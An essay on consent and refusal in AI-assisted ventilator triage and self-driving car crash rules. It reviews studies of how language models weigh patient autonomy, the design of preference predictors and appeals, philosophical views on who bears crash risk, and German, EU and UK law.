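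Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a design in which a language model scores each option against the attributes, and a separate statistical step then picks one. A designer could build a veto between the two steps by deleting any option that overrides a recorded refusal. If respect for refusals were instead added as a seventh attribute, it would work like a penalty whose size depended on the medic, so A's chance of keeping her ventilator could change with who was on duty.

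### What language models do with a patient's wishes

A hospital could also describe its patients to a general-purpose language model and ask for a recommendation. Unlike a simple risk score, the model can process a sentence about a patient's refusal, but that sentence may not affect its recommendation.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements of a patient's values to one cancer case and one heart case and gave the cases to four models. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. Statements about autonomy moved them least, by about 0.4 points. The models may still have taken autonomy into account, because a wish to make one's own decisions does not imply either more or less aggressive treatment. This is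 pilot evidence, since Basu used only two cases and ran each combination once.

This is still a reason to test recommendations as well as explanations. *MedConstBench* (2026), a medical ethics benchmark, includes a criterion for whether a response considers and respects people's "preferences, values, and objections", which a panel of other models scores from 0 to 2. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, lists violations of the right to refuse treatment and, as a separate item, fairness in triage. A model could do well on both items in ordinary cases without anyone learning what it would do when A's refusal deprives B and C of their best chance.

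For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each of which stated the wishes of the patient or surrogate and offered two defensible recommendations. Twelve models and 25 American doctors chose between the recommendations. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model and doctor gave to autonomy, justice, benefiting the patient and avoiding harm. The doctors as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. Across all four principles, the other eight models were no further from the doctors' group weights than most individual doctors were.

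Those percentages are sensitive to which principle the reviewers thought each option served. When other doctors relabelled the options, the ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. The models' consistency is a firmer result. Eleven of the twelve gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The doctors were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Patients with different doctors would therefore get different answers, while a hospital that relied on one model would settle most disputed cases the same way every time. Consistency is good in triage if the hospital chose the weight that the model applies, but here the hospital would not know the weight unless it had run a test like this one on its own version of the model.

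The weight a model gives to autonomy may also depend on who is deciding. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases in which two ethical principles conflicted. Every model favoured justice most, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option, usually as equal shares. In OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual made the decision than when a committee did. This seems worrying for A, since many American guidelines leave ventilator decisions to a committee.

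But Zhao and colleagues compared different cases, not the same case with a different decision-maker. Justice was the principle that competed most strongly with autonomy, and nearly all the cases involving it had a committee. This could explain much of the difference. A better test would present A's case twice and change only who decides.

### Kidneys, coin tosses and groups of models

Experiments on kidney allocation show what rules models use when they are given none, although no patient in these experiments refuses anything. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine models and human respondents chose between two patients who differed in features such as age, drinking and number of dependants. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient was better placed on every feature, but when the features conflicted, several models decided by one feature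 alone. For example, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

The models also rarely tossed a coin when the researchers offered that option, though people often did. Training on 3,960 human decisions raised one model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%. Trained models tossed the coin more often when they had that option, but over 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

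*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite. Human participants and 19 model configurations decided how to allocate a kidney between two patients who differed only in that one had a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking. 67.6% of the human participants gave the kidney to the other patient, while most of the model configurations opted to allocate it at random nearly every time. Models that reasoned before answering picked the patient without the habit in 9.4% of their answers, and the other models did so in 24.7%. The models' answers described the patient as responsible for the habit but rated it unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis.

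Hosseini and colleagues tried other wordings for the random option, including "flip a coin", and got the same result. They concluded that the scenario explains the contrast with the earlier study. The patients differed only in a way the models would not act on. So the same kind of software may rank patients in one case and hold a lottery in the next, depending on which facts staff enter. For A, a fair lottery between the two options would give 1.1 expected survivors and override her refusal half the time. A hospital might defend that policy, but it should adopt it only as a deliberate choice.

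Models that discuss a case together can be less cautious than a model working alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed each case for up to six rounds. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, such as the footbridge case, the groups found the harm more acceptable. Their odds of giving a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times those of a model working alone. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as the switch case.

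Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes them more sensitive to outcomes. The groups of models instead seemed to become less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between people, depending on the model. It is unclear whether taking A's ventilator would count as direct harm, because the software only changes a list and a nurse disconnects her. If it does count, a panel of models could be more willing to override her refusal than any of its members would be alone.

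### Patients who cannot be asked

An advance directive could settle the matter for a sedated patient, but most people never write one. Those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises, according to a review of the arguments about prediction software, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

Without a directive, a surrogate has to decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that the surrogate should choose the same. In a shortage, the factual question is harder to answer because few families have discussed giving up a ventilator for strangers. The moral claim is also harder to defend, since the decision determines what happens to B and C as well, and A's own wish might not settle it even if she were awake to express it.

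Surrogates are often wrong about what patients want, even for ordinary treatment. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to guess. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

Suppose that 70 of 100 sedated patients would refuse to give up their ventilators and 30 would agree. If surrogates judge both groups with 68% accuracy, they will report about 43 patients as willing, and about 22 of those, more than half, would have refused. The 70 to 30 split is invented, but the problem arises whenever real volunteers are a minority and predictions are only fairly accurate. This is a strong reason not to treat a surrogate's guess as a waiver.

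Prediction software might do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the Patient Preference Predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. A newer proposal, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, would instead be a language model trained on the patient's own digital records to simulate her answers.

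Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the personalised version is unnecessary if a patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, because people can read that evidence themselves, with more context than the model preserves. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but at best it will reflect what people like her tend to want.

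*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* emphasises that human surrogates are often inaccurate and that many find the task stressful. Defenders can also point out that nobody can read twenty years of messages in the hour before a triage decision. That is a reason to search the messages with software, but the software could show the relevant passages to the surrogate instead of speaking for the patient. This would answer much of Marchegiani's objection, because the surrogate could see whether A had written seriously about sacrifice or had just shared a film review.

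Rid and Wendler's list of group characteristics for predicting a patient's wishes includes age, ethnicity and religion. If older people in the survey were more willing to give up a ventilator, the software would predict that an 80-year-old who hadn't stated her wishes was willing too, even if she would have refused. In a shortage, she could then lose her ventilator because of what other people her age had said. A prediction about her own treatment could also be mistaken, but it would at least be an attempt to follow what she wanted for herself.

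A designer who uses the penalty rule might multiply the penalty *w* by *q*, the probability that A would refuse. If *w* is 1, an actual refusal carries a penalty of 1, which is more than the gain of 0.6, so A keeps her ventilator. Among the 100 sedated patients, someone whose surrogate reports that she is willing still has a 52% chance of being a refuser, so the penalty is 0.52 and the hospital takes her ventilator. Someone whose surrogate reports a refusal has an 83% chance, so the penalty is 0.83 and she keeps it. Which of them lives therefore depends on a surrogate's guess, which may be wrong. Giving all silent patients the same default avoids this.

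### Recording a refusal

The record needs more than one box for the patient's wishes, because A's refusal to give up a ventilator and B's refusal to go on one have opposite effects. It should also distinguish refusals from demands. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient who has run out of standard treatments and clearly wants aggressive care, while an AI recommends palliative care. The paper treats this as the AI giving too little weight to autonomy, but the patient is demanding a treatment, not refusing one. Software that stored her wish as a refusal of palliative care might trigger a veto by mistake.

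A usable record would have separate entries for these decisions:

- whether the patient refuses the treatment itself
- whether she refuses to give it up, or waives her place
- what she would prefer if the hospital overrules her, such as a weaker breathing device

Staff should ask before they sedate a patient, if there is time. They should record the date, who asked, what the patient knew about the shortage and whether she was competent. If her prognosis changes, they should ask again, and her latest competent answer should replace the earlier ones. Staff should check a waiver once more just before they remove the ventilator, because A cannot correct a mistake afterwards. If A has changed her mind and nobody has updated her refusal, B and C may die because of a preference she no longer has.

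### Review and appeal

A human reviewer can weigh a refusal only if the software shows it separately from the score. With *w* at 1, the penalty rule gives reallocation a score of 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, compared with 0.8 for leaving the ventilator with A. A reviewer who sees only the 0.4 cannot tell whether few patients would survive or more would survive but a patient objects. The screen should show both survival totals, the refusal and the weight the hospital has given it.

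Reviewers also need to know which factors tend to affect a model's recommendations. Hosseini and colleagues warn that when a model correctly assesses a patient's responsibility, a clinician may assume that its recommendation is based on that assessment even if it isn't. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a sympathetic paragraph about A's refusal could wrongly assume that the refusal affected the recommendation. It would help if the software had to show what it would have recommended without the refusal. If the two recommendations are always the same, the refusal has no effect.

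A patient who loses out should be able to appeal if she thinks the software used the wrong test result, her prognosis is better than it calculated, or nobody recorded her refusal. A second doctor could check any of these within hours. An argument that *w* is too low is different, because changing the weight for one patient would be unfair to everyone who lost out under the old one. The hospital should settle the value of *w* before a shortage and publish it.

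Running the same model again would not be a real appeal, because the models in Chandak and colleagues' study consistently gave the same answers when rerun. The hospital also needs a short deadline for appeals, since A would normally keep the ventilator while hers is pending, and B or C might die in the meantime. B and C should have a right of appeal as well. If A keeps the ventilator because of her refusal, B and C have an interest in whether she was competent and whether she really said no.

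### Refusing the software itself

Some patients may object to AI triage whatever it recommends. They can object only if they know about it, and hospitals have not agreed on whether to tell them. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) presents a debate between a hospital group's chief health information officer, a health company's chief executive and a cardiologist.

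Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a triage score that clinicians almost always follow, even if they make the final decision, though the case was about loans and didn't involve a shortage of treatment.

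A patient with a right to refuse the software would still have to go through triage. If A could keep her ventilator by leaving the ranking, everyone in her position would leave it. But she can reasonably ask for a doctor to assess her by the same criteria. This does little harm to other patients if doctors are as accurate as the software. If they are less accurate, some ventilators will go to people with worse chances, and patients who accepted the software will be among those who lose out.

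It also gives patients a reason to seek the most favorable estimate. Suppose *w* is 0.5, and the software estimates A's chance of survival at 0.6 while a doctor estimates it at 0.8. Reallocation gains 0.6 lives by the software's estimate, so she loses the ventilator, but only 0.4 by the doctor's, so she keeps it. To be fair to B and C, the hospital should make her choose between the software and the doctor before she sees either estimate.

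## Who has agreed to the risks a self-driving car imposes?

A patient on a ventilator can at least say no, but when a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car, nobody has time to explain the options to the passenger, let alone consult the pedestrian. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres every second, so it would reach a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in less than a second and a half.

Some automated cars can hand control back to a person in the driver's seat, but Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that a request to take over moments before a collision serves no purpose. Even if a passenger could shout a refusal in time, a car that obeyed it would give a veto only to the people inside, not to those in front of it. A refusal can therefore affect a crash only through an earlier decision, such as a choice the person registered before the journey or a rule that protects a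 whole category of people. For instance, a rule that keeps cars off the pavement treats everyone standing there as having refused to be hit.

### What people accept by using a road

Road users differ in what they know about a self-driving car, what they gain from it and how easily they could avoid it.

| Person | What they can know | What they gain | How they could avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
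| Passenger | That cars crash, but the crash rule only if the maker publishes it | The journey | Travel another way, if there is one |
| Owner | Somewhat more, from manuals and update notices | The use of the car, or its fares | Buy a different car or none |
| Driver of an ordinary car | Little about how the other car will behave | Safer traffic, if self-driving cars crash less | Stop driving, or pay for a safer car |
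| Pedestrian or cyclist on the road | Little about how the car will behave | Safer traffic | Stay off the roads |
| Bystander off the road | Usually nothing | Little | Hardly at all |

Most adults who ride in a car do so voluntarily and know that cars crash, so they can reasonably be said to accept the ordinary risk of a burst tyre or a failed sensor. But they have not thereby agreed to be driven into a wall to spare somebody else, just as a patient who accepts a 1% risk of dying in surgery has not agreed to donate her organs. To consent to a crash rule, a passenger would have to know the rule and have another reasonable way to travel. A child in the back seat has agreed to even less, and the owner's signature on a sales contract does not give consent on behalf of passengers.

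In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that someone who merely travels freely on the highway tacitly consents to obey the country's laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who has to cross a road to buy food is in a similar position.

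*How does the method change what we measure?*, a comparison of ways to survey people about traffic dilemmas, suggests that road users consent to a level of risk that depends on what they do. On this view, a pedestrian on the pavement takes precedence over one who steps into the street. That ranking is plausible, but it can be justified without appealing to consent. A jaywalker who misjudges a car's speed has been careless, which may weaken her complaint if the car hits her, but she hasn't consented to being hit.

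In practice, public authorities accept the risk on everyone's behalf. Krügel's dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024) recounts that the companies Cruise and Waymo received approval in August 2023 to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco, day and night, without safety drivers. Two months later a Cruise cab ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres, and the company lost its licence. Official approval may have made the risk to her legitimate, but she had not consented to it.

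Money also affects who can avoid the risk. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, expects that many people will keep driving ordinary cars because they cannot afford self-driving ones at first. He imagines an ordinary bus with 30 passengers that has swerved into a self-driving car's lane on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will swerve back and probably go over the cliff, with about 28 expected deaths. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus almost certainly continues safely.

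A car that always put its occupant first would stay in its lane. Berkey thinks firms should not introduce such cars, because wealthier people could buy their way out of risks that others would have to bear. If everyone could equally afford a self-driving car, he would allow the cars to favour their occupants to some extent, since people in ordinary cars would have chosen the more dangerous option.

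### People outside the traffic

In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), Hübner and White reject the simple rule of minimising harm. They criticise Gogoll and Müller's argument that the rule is in everyone's own interest. That argument gives bystanders no special protection, because anyone is as likely to be a bystander as to be in any other position. It would let a car drive into a roadside café if this saved more people on the road. Hübner and White compare this to Harris's survival lottery, which also kills people who were in no danger.

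They would still minimise harm among people who are "involved" in an impending crash, but they would protect the "uninvolved" even at the cost of more deaths. This amounts to a veto rule in which the designer presumes the refusal. Hübner and White offer two ways to draw the line and do not choose between them:

- On the *rights reading*, uninvolved people are those who would be unharmed if the car took no new action. They have a right not to be killed, which takes priority over other people's right to be saved. The car may not swerve into occupied lanes, pavements or buildings.
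- On the *claims reading*, uninvolved people are those who can fairly expect to be safe where they are and have not chosen to enter traffic. The car may not drive into places where such people are.

The claims reading draws on a 1976 case of Thomson's. Five railway workmen know their track is dangerous and are paid extra for the risk. A picnicker sits on a side track because the mayor invited him there and guaranteed that it was safe. Thomson thinks that if the mayor controls the trolley, he must not turn it onto the picnicker, even to save the five.

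A designer told to "protect the uninvolved" would have to know which of the two readings to use, because they can give opposite answers. Suppose a car runs off the road towards a woman sunbathing in a park, and can miss her only by going into a ravine with its passenger. On the rights reading, the passenger is uninvolved because he would be unharmed if the car carried on, so the car may not go into the ravine to save her. On the claims reading, the sunbather is uninvolved, so the car should go into the ravine.

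Hübner and White consider the objection that a self-driving car, like Foot's tram driver, will kill someone whichever way it goes and should therefore kill as few people as possible. They reply that the person who designs the algorithm is more like Thomson's bystander than like the driver. This reply is not very convincing, because the bystander did not set the trolley in motion, whereas a carmaker builds the car and puts it on the road. They also reply that the claims reading does not depend on the difference between killing and letting die, which makes it the safer basis for their view.

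A defender of harm minimisation can also answer the claims reading. The survival lottery saves people by using its victims' organs, but a swerving car does not use the bystander on the pavement to save anyone, so one can reject the lottery and still allow the car to swerve. Berkey adds that minimising total harm tends to equalise people's risks because people, like the six before the disaster, rarely know where they will be.

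Hübner and White can accept this, because they think people also want some places where a car will never target them. Other drivers would also find it easier to predict a car that never leaves its lane. Berkey himself makes an exception for pedestrians. He thinks it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one, even to protect several occupants, because pedestrians impose no comparable risk on anyone.

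### People who create the danger

Kauppinen also considers who imposed the risk. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where one man is walking. Kauppinen thinks she must not swerve, even though three people may die instead of one. But if the three were marathon runners who had followed misleading signs onto a road open to traffic, he thinks she should steer towards the man.

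The students are *liable* to the harm, meaning that directing it at them would not wrong them, even if they do not deserve it. On Kauppinen's account, a person is liable if she acted voluntarily, could have known that her action might create a dangerous situation, and had a reasonable alternative. The runners are not liable, because they had no way of knowing that they had left the closed route. Kauppinen would have the car shift risk from people who are not liable to people who are, and minimise harm only where liability does not settle the matter.

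Kauppinen applies this to the sunbather in the park. The car's user has maintained it well and a freak fault has sent it off the road, but he knew that travelling by car can endanger others. The sunbather had no reason to expect danger. Kauppinen concludes that the car should by default steer into the ravine. Because the user is only slightly liable, Kauppinen also suggests that the car might sometimes spare him, perhaps by steering into the ravine with a probability of four-fifths.

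Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that this user did only what other users do and was unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck clears the user of blame but doesn't make it fair to shift the harm to the sunbather. He allows that a human driver might be permitted to save herself. But he argues that a programmer is a third party with no reason to favour the user, and that a rule made in advance exposes the user to only a minute chance of dying.

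The account is harder to defend when sparing one person means killing several. If five commuters are in the car and liability comes before numbers, the car should kill all five, who have done nothing wrong, to spare one sunbather. Kauppinen treats his principle as a presumption that other considerations, such as a catastrophe, can override, but he does not say how many deaths would be enough. Some of the five might not be liable under his own conditions. A child did not choose the journey, and someone on the way to hospital may have had no reasonable alternative.

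The car cannot distinguish these passengers from people going out to lunch, or drunken students from lost runners. Kauppinen accepts that near-future cars will not be able to judge recklessness. He suggests that people might have to take over where collisions with pedestrians are likely, though he expects this would lead to more accidents overall. His default of deciding against the car's user is easier to program, but it relies on a generalisation about why people are in cars.

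### Small risks in ordinary driving

Cars impose most of their risk on others through ordinary driving decisions rather than dramatic choices. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a Google patent in which a self-driving car between a large truck and a small car moves closer to the small car, because a crash with it would probably be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Goodall writes that the car transfers this risk "without anyone's consent".

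Each shift in risk is tiny, as with the software update that moves risk from pedestrians to passengers, but enough of these shifts will kill some people in small cars, even if more people in other vehicles survive.

Following distance raises a similar problem. A self-driving car might leave a bigger gap behind vehicles that do unusual damage in a crash, which tend to be heavy. It would then hit small, cheap cars more often, and their owners may be poorer. Goodall doesn't think this makes the practice wrong in itself, but he thinks designers should have to justify it morally.

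The calculation behind such decisions multiplies how bad an event would be by how likely it is. Another Google patent gives the example of a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing useful information from a camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. These figures are illustrative, but somebody would have to choose similar ones for a real system.

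A strict veto would not work here, because the small car's driver and the truck driver could each refuse any extra risk, and every position in the lane is worse for one of them than some other position. Rigid priorities can also backfire when outcomes are uncertain. Goodall describes a car programmed to avoid hitting other vehicles if possible, which might speed up for a 1% chance of escaping a collision when braking would have made the collision much milder.

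Goodall instead recommends seven questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they decide on it, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure. The driver of the small car gets no benefit from the self-driving car's change of position, did not choose it and probably does not know about it. The self-driving car's maker and occupants do gain. The maker therefore has to justify the change, though this does not prove that the car should stay in the middle.

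Simulations suggest that a self-driving car can take other people's risks into account without adding much risk for its occupants. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios. One was meant to distribute risk fairly, one minimised only the car's own risk, and one ignored risk altogether. The results indicated that accounting for risk made all groups of road users safer. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planner that balanced everyone's risk reduced total traffic risk the most, though its own car faced slightly more risk.

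### The Munich experiments

Krügel ran several experiments with Matthias Uhl on how people think cars should distribute risk. His dissertation describes three online studies with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one dilemma. In the ordinary trolley case, 92% would sacrifice one person to save five. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still would. As that chance rose to 20%, 50% and then 80%, fewer and fewer participants would divert the trolley onto the one.

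At 80%, where one death is expected either way, 49% of participants would still divert the trolley. This near-even split is consistent with a rule of minimizing expected deaths, which favors neither choice at that point. But if everyone followed that rule, all of them would divert the trolley in every case before 80%, whereas support fell gradually. Some participants must therefore have cared about more than expected deaths.

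The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car approaching a narrow stretch of road, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1%, while the chance of hitting the five ranged from 0.2% to 1%. Participants responded much as they had to the trolley. When both chances were 1%, 90% of them would put the single worker at risk.

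Krügel and Uhl (2024) then tested everyday driving in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, an article with the same title as the dissertation. They showed each of 1,807 people in Germany one of 29 traffic situations, with a self-driving car between two other road users, and asked them to place the car using a slider with 99 positions. The other cars carried one to five people, and in some situations a cyclist replaced the car on the right. Participants learned that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. Driving exactly in the middle minimised the total chance of a collision.

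When the other cars each carried one person, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they moved it towards the car with fewer people. In the fitted trend, each extra passenger shifted the car by about two positions, and an increase from one to five passengers shifted it by about nine. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was only marginally significant.

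Some participants imagined being in the self-driving car. Leaving the middle then increased their own chance of dying, yet they still moved away from the fuller car by about 1.6 positions per extra passenger. This shift was not statistically significantly different from the shift when the self-driving car was empty. Krügel and Uhl invited some participants back to check that they understood the risk, and 99 of 108 correctly said that the middle was safest for the self-driving car.

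This suggests that many people would accept a little extra danger to protect a larger group. But the participants only imagined the risk, and Krügel and Uhl propose repeating the experiment with money at stake. The averages also don't show whether any participants would have kept the car in the middle.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on a representative sample's judgments could count as "an implementation of aggregate consensus". They think such judgments carry weight because people make them before they are in real traffic, where their immediate interests could influence them. But no participant had to imagine being in the emptier car, whose occupants bear the extra risk. An average slider position is not any individual's consent, and even people in the emptier car who approved of the rule could consent only for themselves.

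### The German ethics code

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, which published 20 rules in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, and its members included lawyers, philosophers and engineers. The rules do not bind carmakers. They put human life ahead of animals and property. The commission also concluded that a true dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer.

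Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. It forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable". The rule also forbids people who take part in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who do not.

It is not obvious how a car could reduce the number of injuries without trading some victims off against others. The commission's explanation resembles ex ante contractualism, because it relies on the program lowering every road user's risk equally before anyone can identify the victims. The commission compared this to vaccination, which can harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. It refused to infer from this that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several others. It was less sure about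 cases in which several people are already in immediate danger, and said it had not reached full agreement.

The last part of rule 9 resembles the claims reading of Hübner and White, and Kauppinen's view that those who create a danger should bear it. The rule clearly protects someone in a café, but it is unclear whether a pedestrian crossing the road counts as uninvolved. Crash rules will affect many more pedestrians than café customers.

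### What the law requires

Germany put part of this into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. According to Hölzer, section 1e requires the car to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If someone's life will be endangered whatever the system does, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The section does not specify whether three lives outweigh one, and this ban does not settle the question, because the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it.

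The general criminal law, under which Schuster's switchman acts unlawfully, therefore still matters. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, explain that the law may excuse someone who kills to save her own life, but this excuse does not help a programmer who decides for strangers months earlier. Some scholars think that saving one person at another's expense can be justified. Paulo and colleagues describe the regulation of these dilemmas as ambiguous and favour new rules for crashes that designers can plan for.

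In the EU, the 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) likewise prohibits weighing people by personal characteristics. It also prohibits treating the protection of people outside the car as less important than the protection of people inside. A car therefore cannot be designed to always put its passengers first, but it does not have to sacrifice them. An expert group's 2020 report for the European Commission covers ordinary driving as well. According to Krügel and Uhl, the report recommends that cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users and recognises that cars continuously distribute risk.

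UN Regulation 157, which the EU applies, covers automated lane-keeping systems that still need a driver ready to take over. Hölzer lists three conditions for swerving:

- It must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably.

These conditions leave little room for choosing a victim. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, would make braking the default in every crash scenario, because swerving creates risks the car cannot predict well. He also notes that current systems cannot always count the people in front of them. Braking in lane protects most bystanders without the car having to identify them, but it does not protect the three pedestrians at the bend if the car is too close to stop.

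Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Act sets no rule for choosing between victims. Because both aims concern overall safety, a car could meet them while moving some risk from its passengers to cyclists. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

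Britain's Highway Code, written for human drivers, has said since 2022 that those who can do the greatest harm in a collision have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger they pose. It also tells drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 mph. German law requires the same distance in towns and two metres elsewhere. A minimum gap protects every cyclist, including those who never thought to object, and a self-driving car can apply it without knowing who is on the bicycle.

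## Should a car's crash rule be chosen by its passenger, fixed for everyone or left to chance?

Regulators could require every car to use the same ethics setting in unavoidable crashes, just as every car keeps the same minimum gap around cyclists. Or they could allow personal ethics settings, so that each passenger decides how much of her own safety to give up for other people. A car could also choose at random, which would favour nobody.

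### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control with three positions:

- In *altruistic* mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save people outside it.
- In *impartial* mode, it gives every life the same weight and takes the option with the fewest deaths.
- In *egoistic* mode, it saves its passengers, however many other people die.

A passenger could change the setting between trips, for example when she has a child on board. The setting matters only if her own life is at stake. If the car has to hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by and she is safe in both cases, Contissa and colleagues think it should minimise deaths.

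They also describe a continuous knob, because the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain. The passenger picks a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for her own life, and everyone outside the car gets 1 − *w*. In the triage examples *w* was a penalty measured in lives, but here it is a share. For each option, the car multiplies each person's chance of dying by that person's weight and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the lower total.

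Suppose that swerving gives the one passenger a 0.8 chance of death, while staying on course gives each of three pedestrians a 0.5 chance. If the passenger's risk has weight *w* and each pedestrian's has weight 1 − *w*, swerving scores 0.8*w* and staying on course scores 1.5(1 − *w*). The car chooses the option with the lower score, so it swerves only if *w* is below 1.5 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.65.

| Weight on the passenger | Score for swerving | Score for staying on course | What the car does |
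|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.20 | Swerves |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 | Swerves |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | Stays on course |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.08 | Stays on course |

At the tipping point, the passenger's life counts for almost 1.9 times as much as a pedestrian's. The tipping point also depends on the number of pedestrians. It falls to 0.38 with one, so even an impartial car stays on course, and rises to 0.76 with five. A passenger who sets the dial to 0.7 accepts an 80% chance of death to spare five strangers but not to spare three. She may not realize this, so it is doubtful that choosing a setting amounts to informed consent.

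### Who answers for the choice?

Contissa and colleagues think a human driver who stays on course to save her own life can plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die. Necessity is a legal defence for someone who could escape serious danger only by harming another person. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is not in danger, so the defence may not cover him. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would let him program a car to kill many people rather than its one passenger.

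The knob returns the decision to the passenger, whose life is at stake. "The Ethical Knob" argues that a passenger who chose the egoistic mode could plead necessity against a criminal charge, although she might still owe compensation. Her insurer would presumably also charge her more.

This defence looks weaker than they suggest. They list a *present* danger among its usual requirements, but the passenger chooses her setting before the journey, when she is in no more danger than the programmer. They also doubt that the defence would cover extreme settings. For example, if a passenger values her life at 99 times a pedestrian's, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose her to a 2% risk of death. They would let legislators or courts limit such selfishness, and would also hold the manufacturer liable if its knob allowed an unlawful setting.

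*Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020) also defends settings that users can change. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no human is clearly responsible for it. With a setting chosen by the user, it would at least be clear who made a choice, but blaming that person for the result is fair only if they could have understood what the choice meant.

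### Whose consent does a setting record?

The main objection to a personal setting is that only the passenger consents to it. Choosing the altruistic mode waives protection that she might otherwise have claimed. But if she chooses the egoistic mode, she refuses to be sacrificed and shifts the risk to the three pedestrians, who have not agreed to it.

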